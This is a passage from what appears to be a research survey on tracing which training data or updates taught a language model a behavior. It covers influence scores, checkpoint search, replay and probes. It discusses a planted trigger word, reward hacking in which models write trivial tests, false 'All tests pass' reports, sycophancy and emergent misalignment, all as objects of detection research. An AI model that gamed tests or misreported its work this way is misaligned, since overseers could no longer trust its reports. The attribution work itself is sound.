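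*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) compares models' answers to identify which teacher a student learned from, even after the student has been trained further. The method works at the level of whole models, and successive releases of one model may be too similar for it to tell apart, so an auditor could hardly use it to distinguish θ₃₇ from θ₃₈.

It is also hard to tell afterwards which model wrote a text. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026), a classifier identified the source of passages about financial risk with 98.7% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after a change of style. The same study ran three rounds of generation and retraining and could not establish that knowing the source was enough to choose good training data. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), a paper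 on synthetic speech, argues that developers should record how each item was made before anyone tries to attribute behavior to it. For the 200 updates, this record would include the version of the weights that wrote each example, the prompt, the sampling settings and the filter's decisions. Without the prompts and filters, the operators could not regenerate the later batches.

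## Attribution tests in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, called rollouts, and a reward function scores them. A training program then makes the high-scoring responses more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely, and the updated model writes the next batch. The 200 updates go through the same loop, so reinforcement learning is the closest setting to them in which anyone has tested attribution.

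Reinforcement learning differs from a program training directly on text it wrote. People usually supply the prompts, so the model writes only the responses. A rollout can also make the behavior it contains either more or less likely. Training directly on a false test report makes such reports more likely, but in reinforcement learning they become less likely if the report earned a low reward. An operator who searches the log for false reports therefore also needs to know how each one scored.

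### How GRPO compares responses

Many language models train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the program compares their rewards. Each response gets an advantage, which sets how strongly and in which direction training pushes it. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines it as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

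If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Rewards of 8, 0, 0 and 0 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group doesn't change the model, except through any penalty for drifting away from a reference model. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), measures each response against the prediction of a second network, the critic. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO uses less memory because it has no critic, but it usually needs many more responses per prompt.

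### Attribution within one round

In each round of PPO, the agent fills a buffer with records of its actions, trains on the buffer several times, then collects a new one. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues estimate how each record in a single buffer contributed to that round's change in the weights, ignoring its effect on later buffers. They use TracIn to score each record's influence on the log-probability of one action in one situation. To study overall performance, they instead use the log-probabilities of all the recorded actions, each weighted by its advantage.

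The tests used six small games and simulations. In FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes, the records with the most harmful influence scores tended to have the wrong advantage, meaning the critic had rated a bad move as good or a good move as bad. Discarding records with these errors worked about as well in FrozenLake as discarding records by influence score. Discarding by advantage error failed in a larger grid world, possibly because the true advantages were harder to estimate.

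In a highway simulation, researchers tracked which records taught the agent to slow down behind another vehicle. At first, the highest-scoring records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later, records from similar traffic situations dominated. Once learning had nearly converged, most scores were close to zero and largely noise. An auditor who applies the method only after a behavior is well established may therefore learn very little.

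Removing records with negative scores and repeating the round usually improved the agent. Filtering every round this way matched the performance of ordinary training in 20 to 67% fewer rounds. Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, to write less toxic text. Filtering discarded about half the data and reduced total running time to about a quarter.

This simplicity means the method cannot connect an early buffer to a later behavior. Applied to the last of the 200 updates, it would score only the examples in batch 200. The operators could apply it to update 37 only if they already had a reason to suspect that update. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, so a score does not predict what any particular retrained model would do.

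Others have used similar scores to improve the training of language models. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, drop every rollout whose gradient points away from that of a set of human-preferred solutions. Exact-match accuracy on a set of school math problems was 6 to 13 percentage points higher than with ordinary PPO for all five models they tested. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) uses influence functions to choose prompts, with responses collected in advance. These gains show that the scores contain useful information about training data, but they are weak evidence that the scores can identify the cause of a particular behavior, because removing a rollout can help training for many other reasons.

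### Following the effect into later rounds

RL-IF, which Liu and colleagues tested on simulated walking robots, traces a training record's effect on the final model through later rounds of training. It includes both the effect that passes through the weights and the effect that passes through later data. A simpler version leaves out the effect through later data.

On the two walking tasks, leaving it out changed the LDS by at most 0.001. In FrozenLake, Liu and colleagues removed single records, let the agent collect new data, and compared the results of 256 retraining runs with the predicted effects:

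| Method | Correlation with retraining | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| RL-IF, weights only | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| RL-IF, both paths | 0.69 | 0.04 |

Including the second path gave the best average, but the standard errors are too large to show that it beats TracIn. Liu and colleagues suggest that new data mattered more in FrozenLake because the learning rate was 50 times as high as in the walking tasks and the loss was much flatter.

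These tests cover two rounds, so they provide little evidence about 163. Liu and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the second path can add over many rounds, but the proof assumes that the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds since the record was used. Suppose the second path could add at most 10% of the direct effect in the first later round. With a falling learning rate, the limit after 163 rounds is 84% of the direct effect. If every round could add 10%, as it might at a constant learning rate, the limit would be more than five million times the direct effect, which is too large to be useful.

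With later data held fixed, RL-IF's agreement with retraining declined slowly as the horizon grew from one round to five. TracIn agreed well over one round but failed over longer horizons. Local scores tended to overvalue records from late in an episode. Extending the horizon beyond about five rounds did not help in choosing training data. The only test with a language model, which repeated the toxicity experiment, used RL-IF with a horizon of two rounds.

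#### An agent simple enough to replay exactly

If a learner is small enough, the effects of its training updates can be computed exactly instead of estimated. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained a simulated car whose policy is a table with one value for each action in each situation. They logged every update to the table, then replayed the log with some updates left out. Replaying the full log reproduced the trained table exactly.

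The study focused on bad experiences, such as collisions and driving off the road. In the last 1,200 episodes of the hardest task, these made up about 76,000 of the 345,000 updates. The trained car reached its goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, but without the bad experiences it reached the goal from none of them.

Irfan and colleagues then searched for the smallest group of bad experiences behind each of 47 decisions that the trained car and a failing version made differently. In 46 cases, removing or altering that group made the trained car choose the failing version's action, and in 25 a single experience was enough. In one case, the car preferred braking and steering left to driving straight by 6.14 points. Driving straight had taken it off the road in episode 435. Deleting only the penalty from that experience reduced the preference to 0.48, and skipping the experience entirely reversed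 it to −1.49.

Deleting only the penalty shows whether the agent learned from what happened or from the reward attached to it. Operators of a language model could run the same test by replaying a batch with one reward changed. The results would probably be less clean, because an update to a neural network changes its behavior almost everywhere, whereas each update to the table changes only one value. The replays also keep the recorded experiences fixed, so they don't show how a car would have explored without its early accidents.

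### BehaviorTrace: a planted behavior with a known cause

*Which Rollout Taught It That?*, by independent researcher Amit Nautiyal, tests whether attribution can find a cause that the researcher already knows. None of the language-model tests described so far checked this. Nautiyal released the test as BehaviorTrace. It uses Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The planted behavior is to answer with the nonsense word "QZXBT" when a prompt contains another nonsense word, "frobnitz".

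The model first trained for 200 steps on ten written examples of the link, to give it a weak habit that rewards could reinforce. It then trained for 1,000 steps of GRPO, each with four groups of four responses. During the first 200 of these, a program picked half of the responses at random and gave each a bonus of 8 if it contained "QZXBT". The responses that received the bonus are the known cause. Nautiyal ran this three times with different seeds and tested each final model on 20 new prompts containing "frobnitz". The share of replies with "QZXBT" was 100%, 40% and 70%, so the strength of the behavior varied widely between runs that differed only in their seed.

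To confirm that the boosted rollouts caused the behavior, Nautiyal retrained without them. The share of replies with "QZXBT" fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on the three seeds, and removing the same number of random rollouts did not change it. With 20 prompts, the 15-point drop is three replies. On the first seed, about 65% of replies still had "QZXBT" without the boosted rollouts, which Nautiyal attributes to the written examples. These retraining runs came from an earlier version of the experiment, in which the bonus applied throughout training. They support the claim that the bonus caused the behavior, but they do not measure its effect in the runs used to test attribution.

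#### Gradient size did as well as attribution

Each method ranked all the rollouts by their supposed contribution to the behavior. If a run had 1,500 boosted rollouts, for example, the method's precision was the share of its top 1,500 that were boosted:

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the behavior's gradient | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| A simplified form of TRAK | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
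| TracIn at saved checkpoints | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Recent rollouts only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

A precision of 0.4 is more than four times chance, but ranking by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the behavior, did best on two of the three seeds. The ranking restricted to recent rollouts, modeled on the local framework of Hu and colleagues, scored zero because all the boosted rollouts came early.

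GRPO's normalization explains why gradient size worked. A group affects the weights only if its rewards differ, and the bonus made them differ, so the first 200 steps tended to have large gradients. Rewarding any other word would have had the same effect. In a real investigation, operators might still use a stretch of large gradients to decide which period to inspect, but gradient size would not connect that period to the behavior.

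In the first 200 steps, 43 to 47% of the rollouts were boosted. Picking rollouts at random from this period would therefore score 0.43 to 0.47, slightly better than any method in the table. When Nautiyal restricted the ranking to this period, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance, as did a random ranking.

#### One gradient for sixteen rollouts

The test could not have shown much more than this, because the program saved only one gradient per step. All 16 rollouts in a step got the same score, so no method could separate the boosted rollouts from the others within a step. Even a perfect ranking of the steps would have scored only 0.55 to 0.58.

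The operators of the 200 updates want to find a batch, so one gradient per update might be enough. But the methods also failed to identify the steps with the most boosted rollouts, a task closer to the operators' problem. Those steps differed from their neighbors much less than batch 37 differs from the other batches, so the failure does not show that a search for batch 37 would fail.

#### Fluency

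Nautiyal needed a gradient for each rollout to tell individual rollouts apart, but the training logs held only hashes, from which the text can't be recovered. Nautiyal therefore used the model saved at step 100 to generate new groups of responses, and tested whether a method ranked responses containing "QZXBT" above others in the same group. A score of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

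By step 100, the model put "QZXBT" in 82 to 93% of these responses. Responses without it had a low probability, so a method could do well just by favoring probable text. On one set of responses, ranking by the average log-probability of the words scored 0.724, ranking by gradient size scored 0.721, and the two versions of gradient similarity scored 0.669 and 0.652. This confound was weakest for the model that used "QZXBT" least often, which fits this explanation.

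#### Verdicts that changed between samples

Nautiyal then adjusted the scores for fluency. The behavior's gradient now came from pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they contained "QZXBT" or a neutral word. For two of the three models, a second set of responses from the same saved weights gave another measurement:

| Seed | Similarity, first sample | Similarity, new sample | Gradient size, first sample |
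|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.446 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.526 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.629 | not measured | 0.737 |

Only gradient size worked on seed 0, only similarity worked on seed 1, and both worked on seed 2. Nautiyal had decided in advance that similarity would have to clearly beat both chance and gradient size, and it did not do so on any seed.

The new sample for seed 1 raises a more serious concern. The first sample gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.548 to 0.700, which appears to exclude chance. The new sample, from the same model, gave 0.526, which is outside that interval and close to chance. The interval accounted for variation among groups within one sample, but not for variation between samples. An auditor with only one sample could have confidently reported either result.

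#### A more consistent signal in single words

One result held for all three seeds. Instead of taking the gradient of a whole response, Nautiyal took only the part that came from producing "QZXBT". The table gives its cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, with two versions of the behavior's gradient:

| Seed | "QZXBT" where the model actually wrote it | "QZXBT" placed at the start of a reply |
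|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.230 | −0.027 |
| 1 | 0.114 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.295 | −0.111 |

Only the first version aligned with the gradients from the responses, although both involve the same word. A measurement built in the wrong context can hide a real signal or, as on seed 2, point slightly the wrong way. In a whole response, the few tokens that carry the behavior contribute little compared with the rest.

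For the false test reports, this suggests measuring the log-probability of "All tests pass" at the point where the model writes it, after a description of its work, and scoring those words separately in the training examples. The evidence is thin. It comes from one nonsense word, which the model reads and writes with the same weights, and that may explain part of the alignment. The approach may not help with behavior such as flattery, which is spread over a whole response.

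#### The checklist

Nautiyal turned these problems into checks that any attribution test in reinforcement learning should include:

- Rank by gradient size alone, and require the attribution method to do better.
- Calculate the best possible score before choosing a threshold for success.
- Make sure that the saved gradients cover the weights involved in the behavior.
- Build the measurement in the context where the behavior occurs.
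- Compare the method with fluency, and adjust for fluency.
- Repeat the test with several seeds and several samples from each model.

The third check comes from a mistake in an early version of BehaviorTrace, which kept only the first 65,536 numbers of each gradient to save space. These covered the weights for about 43 of the model's tokens, but none for "QZXBT". The corrected version compresses the whole gradient into 65,536 numbers.

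Most of these checks are also useful outside GRPO. The link between gradient size and varied rewards is specific to GRPO's normalization, but large gradients can dominate influence scores in ordinary fine-tuning too. The operators should therefore compare their ranking of the 200 batches with a ranking by gradient size.

#### How far the result reaches

BehaviorTrace is one researcher's test of one small model with one planted word, and its results for single rollouts all come from the model at step 100. Only gradient similarity went through the full set of controls for single rollouts. The test did not include methods that follow an effect through later steps, such as SOURCE and MAGIC, which are best suited to a cause from early in training.

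Using new responses also changes what the test measures. A method that ranks responses containing "QZXBT" above the others has detected the behavior, but the ranking does not show that those responses taught it. Detection was easy here, since searching for the word and checking the recorded advantage would have found nearly all the boosted rollouts. Attribution would be worth doing when the cause does not resemble the behavior, but BehaviorTrace does not cover that case.

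Even so, the study gives strong reason to distrust a single high score. Without the control for gradient size, a precision of 0.42, compared with 0.09 by chance, would have looked like evidence that attribution works in reinforcement learning.

### Prompts and rewards as causes

The cause of a behavior may lie in the training setup rather than in any particular rollout, as with Composer's broken tool calls. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task. In one setup, the prompt described a function, run_tests(), that would check the model's code, but did not provide the function. The model could therefore write its own tests and make them trivial to pass, which resembles the false test reports in the running example.

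Researchers recorded 325 training runs with models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights. They fitted a simulator instead of computing gradients. The simulator tracks how likely the model is to solve each prompt correctly, hack it or do something else. From ten runs of the smaller model, it learned how a reward for hacking one prompt changes behavior on the others. It then predicted when hacks would make up at least half of the larger model's rollouts under eight training plans that were not used to fit it. The median error was 11.3%.

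Repeated runs of the same plan differ so much that predicting from five real runs gave an error of 23.5%. The update at which a bad behavior starts to rise sharply therefore depends partly on chance. Hacking tended to start earlier with larger groups, probably because a rare hack has to appear before a reward can reinforce it. A hack with a 1% chance per response appears at least once in 15% of groups of 16 responses and in 47% of groups of 64.

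The simulator also ranks prompts by how strongly a rewarded hack on each one spreads to others. For the three top prompts, Deng and colleagues show responses that take shortcuts or hardcode the answers. In another setup, such clear hardcoding was at first rare compared with ordinary wrong solutions, but it came to dominate training. They tested the simulator's predictions by changing the order of the prompts. The four orders it favored delayed hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders. This result supports the simulator's account of how hacking spreads, but it is less direct evidence for the ranking of individual prompts, which describes training runs in general rather than the history of one model.

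OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to the "Nerdy" reward with a comparison much like the one used in GRPO. Codex, the company's coding agent, compared outputs from the same training task that did and did not mention goblins or gremlins. OpenAI then tracked the habit over training. It grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only with them. The comparison identified the reward, which was enough for OpenAI to remove it, but did not identify the particular rollouts that taught the habit. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, and it showed the habit too.

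The operators could make a similar comparison if their log records which examples the filters accepted and rejected. For each prompt, they would check whether the filters accepted false test reports more often than honest ones. If this happened in every batch, the filters would be a more likely cause than batch 37.

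## Locating the responsible update with checkpoints, retraining and probes

The operators can find out when a behavior appeared by running the same test on saved checkpoints and looking for the point where the results change. This requires no gradients, takes far less computation than attribution, and doesn't rely on a formula staying accurate over 16,300 steps, so it is the natural place to start.

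### Searching the checkpoints

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough* (2026) defines a behavioral shift as a change in some metric that exceeds a chosen threshold between one version of a model and the next. In the running example, θ₀ doesn't report tests that it never ran and θ₂₀₀ does, so at least one shift lies between them. If the behavior appeared once and stayed, the operators can use binary search. They test the checkpoint in the middle of the range, discard the half that can't contain the shift, and repeat. Because 2⁸ is 256, 200 updates need at most eight tests:

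| Checkpoint tested | 100 | 50 | 25 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False test reports | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

The behavior is absent at checkpoint 36 and present at checkpoint 37, so it appeared in update 37.

Comparisons like this have worked on real models, though with only a few training stages to choose from. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the open model OLMo 3 gives a correct answer and then abandons it when the user objects. The rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after the next stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. It stayed about the same through the final stage, reinforcement learning.

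#### How many responses to sample

If the behavior is a fixed phrase, the operators can compute its log-probability directly. Otherwise they have to sample responses and count. To tell a rate of p₁ from a rate of p₂ with a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, they need about this many responses from each checkpoint:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

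For 2% and 5%, this is 7.84 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, or about 585. A slightly more exact formula gives 590. Telling 2% from 50% takes only about ten.

One wrong result sends a binary search into the wrong half of the remaining checkpoints. In the search above, three tests must detect the behavior, each with probability 0.8, and five must avoid a false alarm, each with probability 0.975. If the tests are independent, the chance that all eight are correct is 0.8³ × 0.975⁵, or about 45%. Raising that chance to 95% takes roughly 1,850 responses per checkpoint. At the least, the operators should retest checkpoints 36 and 37 with a large sample before accepting the result.

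*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a sequential test, which evaluates the evidence as responses come in. Users can set how much change to tolerate, and the test detected shifts in toxicity and translation quality using hundreds of prompts.

### Where the search goes wrong

#### Behavior that comes and goes

Suppose the false reports appear at update 37, vanish at update 81 and return at update 121. A binary search that starts at checkpoint 100 finds no false reports there, discards the first half of the log and ends at update 121. That update did change the model's behavior, but the search missed the original cause at update 37.

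Such reversals happen in ordinary training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed two language models trained on web text and measured their preference for the correct name in prompts that repeat a name. In both models, the score fell to about −0.26, which means they preferred the wrong name. One later recovered to +0.14, while the other ended at −0.23.

One safeguard against this is to test every tenth checkpoint before searching. This takes 20 tests, plus four more for each interval in which the result changes. A change that reverses within fewer than ten updates can still go unnoticed.

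#### Behavior that builds up

If the rate of false reports rises by 0.1 percentage points per update from a base of 2%, it reaches 5% at update 30 and 10% at update 80. The update the search finds then depends entirely on the threshold.

Change-point detection uses the whole curve instead. One method, CUSUM, keeps a running total of each measurement's deviation from the average. For the measurements 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3, the running total is −0.8, −1.6, −2.4, −1.2 and 0, and the low point of −2.4 marks the change after the third measurement. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) used CUSUM and a similar tool to date when sensitivity to grammar emerged. Its checkpoints were closer together early in training, when behavior changed fastest. CUSUM always returns a date, even when the measurements climb steadily, so the operators should plot them before trusting it.

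#### Triggers that nobody tests

A behavior may appear only with a certain kind of prompt. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports that OLMo 2 refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor both before and after preference training. When "(no more than 50 words)" was added to the request, the model still refused every time before preference training but complied in 95% of its responses afterward. A standard safety test without length limits would have missed this change.

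The operators should therefore build the test from the prompts in the original incident and variations of them. If they have only a general worry, a search tool may help. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) presents SURF, which takes a description of a failure and searches for combinations of prompt features that produce it. SURF needs no access to the weights, so the operators could run it on every checkpoint.

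#### Taught earlier, released later

The update at which a behavior appears may only have brought out something the model had already learned. Rosser and Lee found signs of this in OLMo 3, as reported in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned a version that had not yet become an assistant, and it acquired habits such as presenting both sides of a political question, even when the fine-tuning data consisted only of coding problems. For several of these habits, starting the model's reply with "Okay," before any fine-tuning brought its behavior close to that of the fine-tuned model. Rosser and Lee suspect that the habits belong to an assistant persona from earlier training, which almost any chat data can bring out, but they say this needs more investigation.

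Later training can also hide a behavior. The best-studied examples come from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when GPT-4o trained on insecure code began to give malicious answers to ordinary questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in several settings, including reinforcement learning, and found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restores good behavior. That is only a few batches in the running example, so two or three harmless updates after update 37 could suppress the false reports. If the tendency survived underneath, the search might identify whichever update brought it back as the cause.

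The operators can test for a release by applying other batches to the checkpoint before the suspect update. If an unrelated batch also brings out the behavior, the content of the suspect batch is probably not the cause, and they should examine earlier training. Even pretraining may matter, since *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that the composition of the pretraining data affects how misaligned a model later becomes.

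### Replay without the suspect batch

A checkpoint search shows when a behavior appeared. To test whether batch 37 caused it, the operators retrain from checkpoint 36 without that batch, using either the recorded later batches or newly written ones.

The replay needs two comparison runs, both starting from checkpoint 36 so that all the runs share the same history. The first leaves nothing out and should reproduce θ₂₀₀ if the records are complete. The second leaves out a different batch, chosen at random, because any omission alters every later update. Repeating each run with several seeds shows how much the outcome depends on chance.

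Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used similar controls. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, with 12 runs for each condition. Removing the examples with the highest influence scores lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing those with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Removing random examples barely changed the rate, which suggests that the five-point drop was not just an effect of training on less data.

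The cost depends mostly on the age of the batch. The table uses the 30 to 45 seconds per update that Zweiger and colleagues needed for SEAL. The full test consists of the replay and both comparisons, with five seeds each:

| | Batch 37 | Batch 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates in one replay | 163 | 10 |
| Time for one replay | 1.4–2 hours | 5–8 minutes |
| Updates in the full test | 2,450 | 155 |
| Time for the full test | 20–31 hours | 1.3–1.9 hours |

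At half an hour per update, the full test would take 51 days for batch 37 and about three days for batch 190. Operators of a large model might be able to run only one or two seeds.

Five seeds per condition are enough to detect a large effect. With the between-seed variance of 1.76 from the earlier example, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.84, so an effect of 4.0 would be easy to detect. Detecting an effect of 1.0 with 80% power would take about 28 runs per condition.

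All these runs share the first 36 updates, so they can't show what would happen with a different training history. Machine unlearning, where developers try to remove the effect of certain data from a trained model, has a related problem. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) used 75 training seeds and found that repeating the removal on one trained model is no substitute for training more models. Operators who want to know whether batches like 37 generally cause false reports would have to start again from θ₀.

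#### Shortcuts from machine unlearning

*A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) defines exact unlearning as producing the same distribution of models as training without the deleted data, and retraining is the simplest way to achieve it. One shortcut, SISA, trains separate models on separate parts of the data, so a deletion affects only one of them. SISA doesn't suit the 200 updates because each update builds on the one before.

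*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) instead makes the replay exact by logging 32 bytes for each small group of examples processed. These hold the random seed, the learning rate, the step number and several checks against corruption. The log would take 640 kilobytes for the 20,000 steps in the running example, with one record per step. It doesn't contain the examples or the list of their identifiers, which the operators have to store separately.

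### Ranking data by internal representations

A replay requires a suspected source of the behavior, and a checkpoint search may leave several. Attribution methods can rank them. Some of the most promising recent ones use the model's activations, which are the numbers each layer computes as the model reads a text. A behavior often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, and a probe is such a direction. The data most likely to have taught the behavior should point in the same direction.

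Xiao and Aranguri built their probe from 150 harmful requests that OLMo 2 refused before preference training and answered afterwards. For each request, they fed both responses to the earlier version and subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer. They averaged the 150 differences to get the probe. They then computed the same kind of difference for each of the 378,000 training pairs, subtracting the activations for the rejected response from those for the accepted one, and ranked the pairs by how similar this difference was to the probe, measured by cosine similarity.

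They then changed the data, retrained from the earlier checkpoint and tested the result on 120 new requests:

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% |

The probe beat a gradient-based method and a language model that judged toxicity, except when the fewest pairs were removed. Ranking the data with the probe cost about $30 in computing, versus $320 with the gradients and $500 with the judge. Many of the top-ranked pairs looked mislabeled, with the harmful answer marked as better. These results are good evidence that the method finds causes, but 30,000 pairs are 8% of the data, 16 times the share of batch 37.

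#### Concept Influence

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) keep the influence formula but change the measurement to *f* = v · a, where v is the direction of a probe and a is the activations on a test prompt. This avoids a weakness of ordinary queries, which tend to match the wording of a particular response more than the behavior in it.

Treating the inverse Hessian as the identity and ignoring how activations depend on the weights leads to two simpler scores. The times below are for 1,000 examples and leave out the calculation of the inverse Hessian:

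| Method | What it computes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | the usual formula | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | the usual formula with *f* = v · a | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | v · (activations for the training response − activations for the model's own response) | 142 |
| Vector filter | v · activations for the training response | 57 |

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment. They mixed harmful and harmless examples in equal parts, removed the top-ranked examples and retrained. Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The simpler scores did well when the bad data resembled the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on flawed math solutions. False test reports could cause the same problem if the training examples look like ordinary coding work.

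Self-generated data may also weaken the projection difference. The method measures how the training text differs from what the model would have written, but in the running example the model wrote that text itself. Any difference has to come from the prompts, the filters or chance.

#### Activation is not causation

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, show how a plausible ranking can be misleading. They compared models fine-tuned on good and bad advice using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features. Some of the features that grew stronger did control the behavior. Adding one of them to the activations of a well-behaved Gemma 3 model made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

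Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated such features. The top documents featured villains, domination and manipulation, but fine-tuning on them didn't reliably cause misalignment. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that another model wrote from the same documents produced misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, compared with about 4% for pairs based on random documents. The content therefore mattered, but so did either the format or the model-written phrasing, and the experiment can't separate those two. They describe their attribution as correlational, partly because they didn't have the models' real pretraining data.

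*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) reports a more encouraging filtering result. Removing the examples closest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5% and worked better than using a language model as a judge.

### When no small group of examples is responsible

The probe method failed when Blank and colleagues applied it to sycophantic agreement. Removing up to 60,000 of about 260,000 preference pairs did not reduce the behavior. Reading the data didn't help either, because only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model giving up a correct answer. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs produced the full effect, so more than 70% of the data could be removed without weakening it.

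The cause was the choice of models used to write the data. In half the pairs, a large model had written every accepted response and a small model every rejected one, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on those pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. With the labels reversed, the rate was 0.6%. Blank and colleagues repeated the training with 15 pairs of models, and the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates predicted most of the variation in the result.

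This seriously limits the ranking of single examples, but it matters less for finding a batch. If every example in batch 37 carried a little of the signal, leaving out the whole batch would still remove it. If all 200 batches carried it, the operators would have to compare prompts, filters or model versions instead. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found comparable sycophancy per example in fine-tuning and preference data, which suggests that such signals aren't confined to one kind of data.

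Rosser and Lee reached a similar result for other behaviors. They ranked 25,000 fine-tuning examples using probes, gradients and a language model as judge, then removed the top 10% or 25%. For most behaviors, this worked no better than removing random examples, though refusing harmful requests was the main exception. Even removing all bold formatting from the training data didn't make the model use less of it.

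The same methods did much better on a planted cause. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones and removed half of the total:

| Method | Misaligned answers after retraining | Share of the bad examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 18.7% | 0% |
| Random | 13.9% | 50% |
| EK-FAC | 12.2% | 71% |
| Activation shift | 6.1% | 68% |
| Probe | 2.7% | 76% |
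| Language model as judge | 0.0% | 97% |

The judge performed best because the bad advice was easy to recognize. The activation method removed slightly fewer bad examples than EK-FAC but halved the misalignment, so it presumably found the examples that contributed most to it. A reader can also spot the false reports in batch 37, so having a language model read the suspect batches is worth trying early.

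Paulo and colleagues give a reason to remove the whole batch when replaying training, instead of removing only its top-ranked examples. A random 5% of their bad-advice data, about 295 examples, taught the model as much misalignment as the full set. When they repeated examples to keep the number of training steps constant, the most influential 1% taught it nearly as much. Training ten times on a batch of 100 examples could therefore change a model's general behavior, and deleting the 20 worst examples might leave the effect intact.

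### Recording attribution data during training

Most attribution methods recompute the training gradients after training has finished. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026), a tool released in September by the developer of BehaviorTrace, saves a compressed copy of each example's gradient during training. In the same pass, it collects the curvature statistics for an approximation like EK-FAC. It stores each gradient with its data lineage, a record of the example's source file and rows.

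Saved gradients would be useful for the 200 updates because they date from when the model learned each example and can later be used to investigate behaviors that nobody has noticed yet. At 2 kilobytes per gradient, as in the tool's simplest version, the 200,000 gradients from ten passes over 20,000 examples would take up 400 megabytes.

There is good evidence that Traceprop has low overhead. In LoRA fine-tuning of a model with 1 billion weights, it added 2.6% to the training time, compared with 10.7% for the best setup of LogIX, an existing tool. With 6.9 billion weights, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%.

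The evidence for accurate attribution is much weaker:

| Test | Traceprop | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| LDS on a very small transformer | 0.641 | LogIX 0.639 |
| LDS on a model with 160 million weights | 0.070 | LogIX 0.065, random −0.014 |
| Finding wrong labels (AUC, 0.5 is chance) | 0.795, or 0.781 with curvature | gradient size alone 0.795 |

The result in the second row is hardly above zero, and Nautiyal reports that the noise in that test was too large to distinguish the methods. In the third, the tool added nothing to a ranking by gradient size. In a search for planted backdoors, a simple comparison of internal representations did better than the tool. Nautiyal acknowledges these failures and presents the tool as a more efficient way to collect the data for existing scores.

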